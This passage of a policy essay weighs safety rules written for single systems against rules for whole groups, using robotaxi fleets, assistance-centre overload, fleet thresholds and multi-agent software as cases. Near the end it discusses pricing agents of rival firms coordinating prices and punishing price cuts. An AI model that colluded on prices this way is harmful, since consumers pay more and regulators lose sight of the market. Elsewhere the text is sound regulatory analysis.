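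Many of these proposals come from a small group of people. Marta Bieńkiewicz, who manages policy at the foundation, also co-wrote the January critique of the Article 73 guidance and reviewed Nugteren's brief. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent assessments would be.

Procurement is the easiest measure to start with because it needs no new law. A large hospital group could buy only agents that log their handoffs, name the other agents they call and state storage temperatures in degrees. Nugteren recommends that EU bodies write templates for such contracts, since buyers have no standard way to specify how an agent should behave with other agents. A contract binds only the firms that sign it, so X would have to pass the same terms on to Y, and Y to Z.

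## Should safety rules be written per system or per group?

Whether lawmakers should add rules for whole groups to laws written for single systems depends on what such rules can prevent, what they cost and whether anyone can comply with them.

### Three positions

One position is that safety rules should be written for each system. An inspector can test a single system before anyone uses it. One party, usually the manufacturer, can fix any faults the test finds and is responsible if it doesn't. Many group failures also begin with one faulty member, so improving individual systems makes the group safer.

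Good evidence supports the last premise. Reid and colleagues cite a study of teams in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors. Another study they cite attributes about one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents, so about two in three had other causes. Small improvements to each agent also compound. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain is right about 77% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, the chain is right about 95% of the time.

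Some accidents have nothing to do with the group. In 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Insurance Journal. Koopman notes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that the car began dragging the pedestrian without waiting for remote help. A better rule for what a car does after a collision might have prevented that, but a larger team of remote assistants would not have.

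Most product certification and much of the EU AI Act follow this position, but few people seem to defend it without exceptions. Goemans and colleagues discuss a related view that the best place to address dangerous capabilities is the underlying model, because it still limits what anyone can build with it. They also discuss the objection that adding other kinds of governance too early would spread resources thin and leave governance fragmented.

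Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the whole system of interacting agents. Their reasons are that interaction produces failures that can't occur with one agent, that failures can't be divided up among individual agents, and that one agent's error can spread or grow as others act on it. Their conclusion follows for a deadlock, where no single agent is at fault, but less clearly for an error that starts with one agent and spreads, because correcting that agent may be the easiest remedy. They accept that many of the failures they examine are of this kind, and they want a responsible party for every agent, so they are not proposing that anyone stop testing agents individually.

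The third position combines both kinds of rule. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to meet a minimum standard before it enters a market, and would also regulate the market itself. Goemans and colleagues want to complement the governance of models, not replace it. Koopman and Cummings take a similar approach to robotaxis. Supporters of this position argue that neither kind of rule covers every hazard, that each makes the other more effective, and that the added protection is worth the expense of running both. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because a regulator would have to estimate how many failures the second kind of rule prevented.

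### Averages and the people they leave out

A limit on a fleet's total harm permits any distribution of that harm. Suppose a city allows a robotaxi fleet ten injuries a year across ten districts with equal traffic. Nine districts average 0.5 injuries each and the tenth has 5. The total of 9.5 is within the limit, but people in the tenth district face ten times the risk of people elsewhere. The operator could let injuries in that district increase if it reduced them in the others.

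Replacing the limit with a rule for each car does not solve this problem, because a car's injury rate is also an average, as the freeway construction zones showed. Regulators can address it by adding a limit for each district or group of people, much as the FAA's draft handbook covers individual risk alongside fleet risk.

Such limits are hard to check. In a district that averages 0.5 injuries a year, at least one injury occurs in about 39% of years even if the risk has not changed. A regulator would need data on more common events, such as hard braking or near misses, to notice early that a district had become more dangerous.

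The two limits can also conflict. Suppose an update would reduce injuries across the city from ten a year to seven, but raise them from one to two among wheelchair users. A limit on the total favours the update. A rule that no group may become less safe forbids it, which would mean three more injuries a year overall. People disagree about whether a gain for many justifies a loss for a few, and more data will not settle that. A regulator could allow the update on condition that the operator corrects the new fault by a deadline, but wheelchair users would bear the extra risk in the meantime.

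### Splitting a fleet to stay under a threshold

If extra duties begin at 1,000 cars, a company with 1,500 cars could avoid those duties by dividing its fleet between two subsidiaries. It can also be unclear whose cars count towards which limit, even when no one is trying to avoid a rule. In August 2026, Nevada allowed Uber to run up to 1,000 robotaxis in the county around Las Vegas, according to Dnistran's *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*. Uber relies on cars from two partners, Motional and Zoox, and Zoox already had its own permit for 100. If the state counts the two permits separately and Uber uses only Zoox cars, 1,100 Zoox cars could be on the road.

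The best reply is to group cars by the source of the hazard. For a software flaw, the group is every car with the same software. For an overloaded assistance centre, it is every car that calls the centre, and for blocked streets, every car in the area. Dividing a company on paper doesn't change how many cars are in each group. But one car then belongs to several groups, so the regulator needs to know its software, location and support arrangements as well as its owner.

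Software agents are harder to count because creating another one costs almost nothing. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents per owner. A threshold for each account would have little effect there, and a threshold for each owner would require identity checks that nobody can impose on an open population.

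Keeping thresholds secret, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest for monitoring, would not work for a legal duty, because an operator has to know when the duty begins. A duty that rises gradually with fleet size gives operators less reason to split a fleet. If a requirement costs $2 million a year and starts at 1,000 cars, adding the thousandth car costs the operator $2 million a year. If the requirement instead costs $2,000 a year for each car from the start, an operator with 1,000 cars pays the same total, but each car adds only $2,000.

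### Limits on members that did nothing wrong

Suppose a city caps robotaxis at 2,000 and allows two companies 1,000 each. Company A's cars spend 1% of their time stopped in traffic lanes, and company B's spend 5%. On average, A has 10 stopped cars at any moment and B has 50. A could fairly complain that the city is limiting its fleet because of B's cars.

The city could limit stopped cars instead. If each company may have an average of 30 cars stopped at a time, A can run 3,000 cars and B 600. The total number of stopped cars remains 60, while the number in service rises from 2,000 to 3,600. B also has a reason to improve its cars, since halving the time they spend stopped would double the fleet it may run.

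This solution does not help when all the members are alike. If 21 identical agents overload a database that can serve only 20, none is more to blame than the others. Reid and colleagues note that some harms result from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Similarly, the last person to enter an overloaded lift may have to step out despite being no heavier than the others. In such cases the limit is a way to share scarce capacity, and the remaining dispute is whether to share it by turns, price or urgency.

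### Who gets to watch the interactions?

Enforcing some group-level rules requires someone to see what many firms' agents are doing. That observer could learn trade secrets and private information, and might use its position against a rival. Goemans and colleagues examine whether cloud companies could monitor their customers for dangerous misuse of AI, but question whether monitoring customers' content on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Critics have also called identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules.

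Many group-level constraints need much less information. The owner of a database can enforce a limit on requests by counting them, without reading any. A competition authority can check prices for signs of coordination. When only the content reveals the danger, Goemans and colleagues suggest that someone inspect selected logs only if an automatic filter flags the content and computing use also rises sharply.

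Suppose agents have 10 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter flags all 10, along with one in 1,000 of the others, so a reviewer would read about 10,000 innocent conversations. If a sharp rise in computing use accompanies every harmful conversation but only one in 100 of the innocent ones, reviewing only conversations with both signals would reduce the innocent ones to about 100. The reduction would be smaller if the same innocent activities tended to trigger both signals.

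Tomašev and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies the authority to monitor agents, investigate incidents and intervene. This makes it harder for one captured body to hide what it does. But if each body can stop the market alone, an attacker has more bodies to target, and if two must agree, an emergency stop takes longer. In open environments, as Reid and colleagues point out, there is no platform between the agents, so by default nobody can monitor the population.

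### Would stricter margins for each system suffice?

Individually safe systems can form an unsafe group. Tightening the rule for each system can prevent this for some hazards, but how much the rule must restrict each system depends on what causes the failures.

Suppose random faults stop cars 300 times a year in a fleet of 1,000, and one blackout a year stops another 300 cars in a single evening. Better parts reduce the random stops by 90%, to 30. The yearly total falls from 600 to 330, but the blackout still stops 300 cars in one evening. If the operator must halve the total, the better parts leave it 30 stops short, and even perfect parts would prevent only 30 more.

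A stricter margin can even make the group less safe, though an inspector who tested one car would probably approve of the extra caution. Koopman notes that the more cautious the cars are, the larger the surge of help requests that remote staff may face. In the invented blackout described earlier, 12 assistants could support 96 moving cars. If a more cautious setting doubles the requests, they can support only 48, and keeping all 800 cars moving would take 200 assistants instead of 100.

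A defender of per-system rules could reply that the rule should instead require every car to cross dark junctions without help. That would prevent this surge, but someone would have to foresee each situation in which many cars might need help at once. Axios' *Future of Mobility* quotes Koopman as saying that people can "muddle through" novel situations, where machine learning is at its worst. Cars are therefore likely to keep needing people's help in emergencies that nobody planned for.

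For software agents, a stricter margin often means fewer permissions. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow agents would provide less general capability for the same computing power. They consider this trade-off worthwhile because people could isolate failures and trace them to particular agents. Their plan also depends on rules for how the agents connect, so it is partly a group approach.

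When every firm has complied with per-system rules and the group still fails, no one is clearly responsible, even though supporters count clear responsibility as a strength of these rules. A law could solve this by naming a responsible party in advance, such as the owner of the shared database. But the owner would then have to control the total, which is a group-level rule with one party in charge.

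### Duties that grow with the fleet

Koopman and Cummings want robotaxi companies above a certain fleet size to meet extra permit requirements, to ensure that they can deal with large-scale failures. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman argues that almost every incident would happen again, and more often, with a fleet 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in December 2025. Herger (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that the company had 4,000 to 4,500 by October 2026 and planned to increase its fleet fivefold. An incident that occurred once a year among 2,500 cars would occur eight times a year among 20,000 if the rate per car stayed the same.

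Fleet size is the simplest trigger for extra duties, but it can be a misleading measure of the risk from local hazards. A blackout in one city can affect all 1,000 of a company's cars if they all operate there, but only about 67 if they are spread evenly over 15 cities. The trigger should therefore be the number of cars in one area for local hazards and the size of the whole fleet for software flaws.

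Several authorities have used or proposed fleet limits:

- In San Francisco, the SFCTA has outlined five permit stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service. Each stage limits such things as fleet size, area, hours and weather, and a company advances according to its performance, as SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* explains.
- In London, a committee of the city's assembly wants Transport for London to issue robotaxi permits and set fleet limits under national rules planned for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).
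- In Nevada, the first reported limit was far lower than the later one. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, also describes a speed limit of 45 miles an hour and a ban on airport pickups. Two days later, Dnistran reported the permit for 5,000.

A Tesla engineer called 5,000 a ceiling and did not expect to reach it within a year, so the limit will probably not restrict the fleet during the permit's first 12 months. The SFCTA's stages address growth more directly, but a good record with 100 cars is weak evidence about whether 1,000 could fail together. Each stage would need to include a test at the next fleet size, for example by sending the assistance centre as many simulated requests as the larger fleet could produce.

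Whether such duties penalise larger fleets depends on how the harm grows with fleet size. Independent failures rise in proportion to the fleet, so they justify the same duty for each car. When many cars ask for help at once, total waiting time grows faster than the fleet. If 120 cars ask at once and 12 assistants each answer one request a minute, the last car waits 10 minutes and the total wait is about 600 minutes. With 240 cars and the same staff, the total is about 2,400 minutes. Doubling the staff cuts it to about 1,200, which restores the original average wait. Requiring staff in proportion to the fleet therefore addresses the larger hazard without penalising the larger company.

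On ordinary days, a large fleet needs fewer spare staff per car because independent requests even out. The number of requests typically varies by about 4% from hour to hour in a fleet that averages 600 an hour, and by about 13% in one that averages 60. A fixed staffing ratio based on the small fleet would make the large one hire more people than it needs on most days. Large operators could fairly ask to meet a target for waiting times instead, provided they also meet it in a simulated blackout. MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) treats staffing ratios as one of seven elements of a scalable operations centre, alongside incident response and operational resilience.

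An operator of a large fleet can also have a duty to keep cars running. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026) propose that regulators require robotaxi companies to maintain a large enough fleet for emergencies. If many residents have given up their own cars, an operator that withdraws its fleet in a wildfire may leave them stranded. This minimum conflicts with reducing the fleet whenever requests for help surge, unless the company has enough staff to keep the required cars moving.

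Exempting small companies from a duty helps newcomers compete. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to account for scale for this reason, and Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing can favour established firms. The exemption is safest for hazards that grow with the fleet. It is less safe for a hazard like bad brakes, because a pedestrian in front of the car is in the same danger whether the company owns ten cars or 10,000.

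### Four hazards compared

| Hazard | Possible rule for each system | Possible rule for the group | Who could comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defective sensor | The car compares its sensors and stops safely if they disagree. | Check every car that has the same part. | The manufacturer |
| An overloaded assistance centre | The car handles common problems without help. | Keep the number of active cars within what the staff can support. | The operator, or a contractor that serves several operators |
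| Price coordination between rival firms' agents | A pricing program may not punish every price cut. | Investigate when prices stay well above the competitive level. | Each seller for its own program, and a public authority for the market |
| A flaw in a model that many operators use | The developer tests the model, and each operator keeps a fallback. | Limit how much of a critical service depends on one model. | The developer, each operator, and a regulator for the limit |

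The defective sensor is the strongest case for per-system rules. A manufacturer can build in the check and test it on one car, without knowing about the rest of the fleet. A cap on the fleet would reduce the number of people exposed to the defect but would not make any car safer. The rest of the fleet matters only once an inspector finds a defect that other cars might share.

A rule for each car can reduce demand on the assistance centre, but only a rule for the fleet can keep that demand within the staff's capacity. A single operator can comply with a fleet rule because it knows how many cars and assistants it has. But if several operators hire the same contractor and all rely on the same assistants, as with the tow trucks in the earlier example, only the contractor knows the total.

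No seller can guarantee a competitive market price, because each sets only its own price. Punishing every seller for high prices would also be unfair to any whose costs had risen. High prices are therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as a breach. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching records of agents' transactions for signs of price-fixing between supposedly independent agents. If an investigation finds that a program punishes price cuts, its owner can be ordered to change it, and one firm can carry out that order alone.

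Suppose 100 hospitals each choose the same AI model for sorting urgent calls because it is the most reliable. Each choice is sensible, but one flaw could stop the service at all 100. The developer is best placed to find and fix the flaw, unless anyone can download the model and run it independently, because the developer then can't be sure that every hospital installs the fix. A regulator could limit the model to 60 hospitals, but the other 40 would then have to use a less reliable one.

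Requiring every hospital to be able to work without the model for a day avoids that choice. A hospital can comply without knowing which model the others use, so a per-system rule may be the more practical defence against a group failure in this case. The rule stops working if all 100 hospitals plan to call in temporary staff from the same agency.
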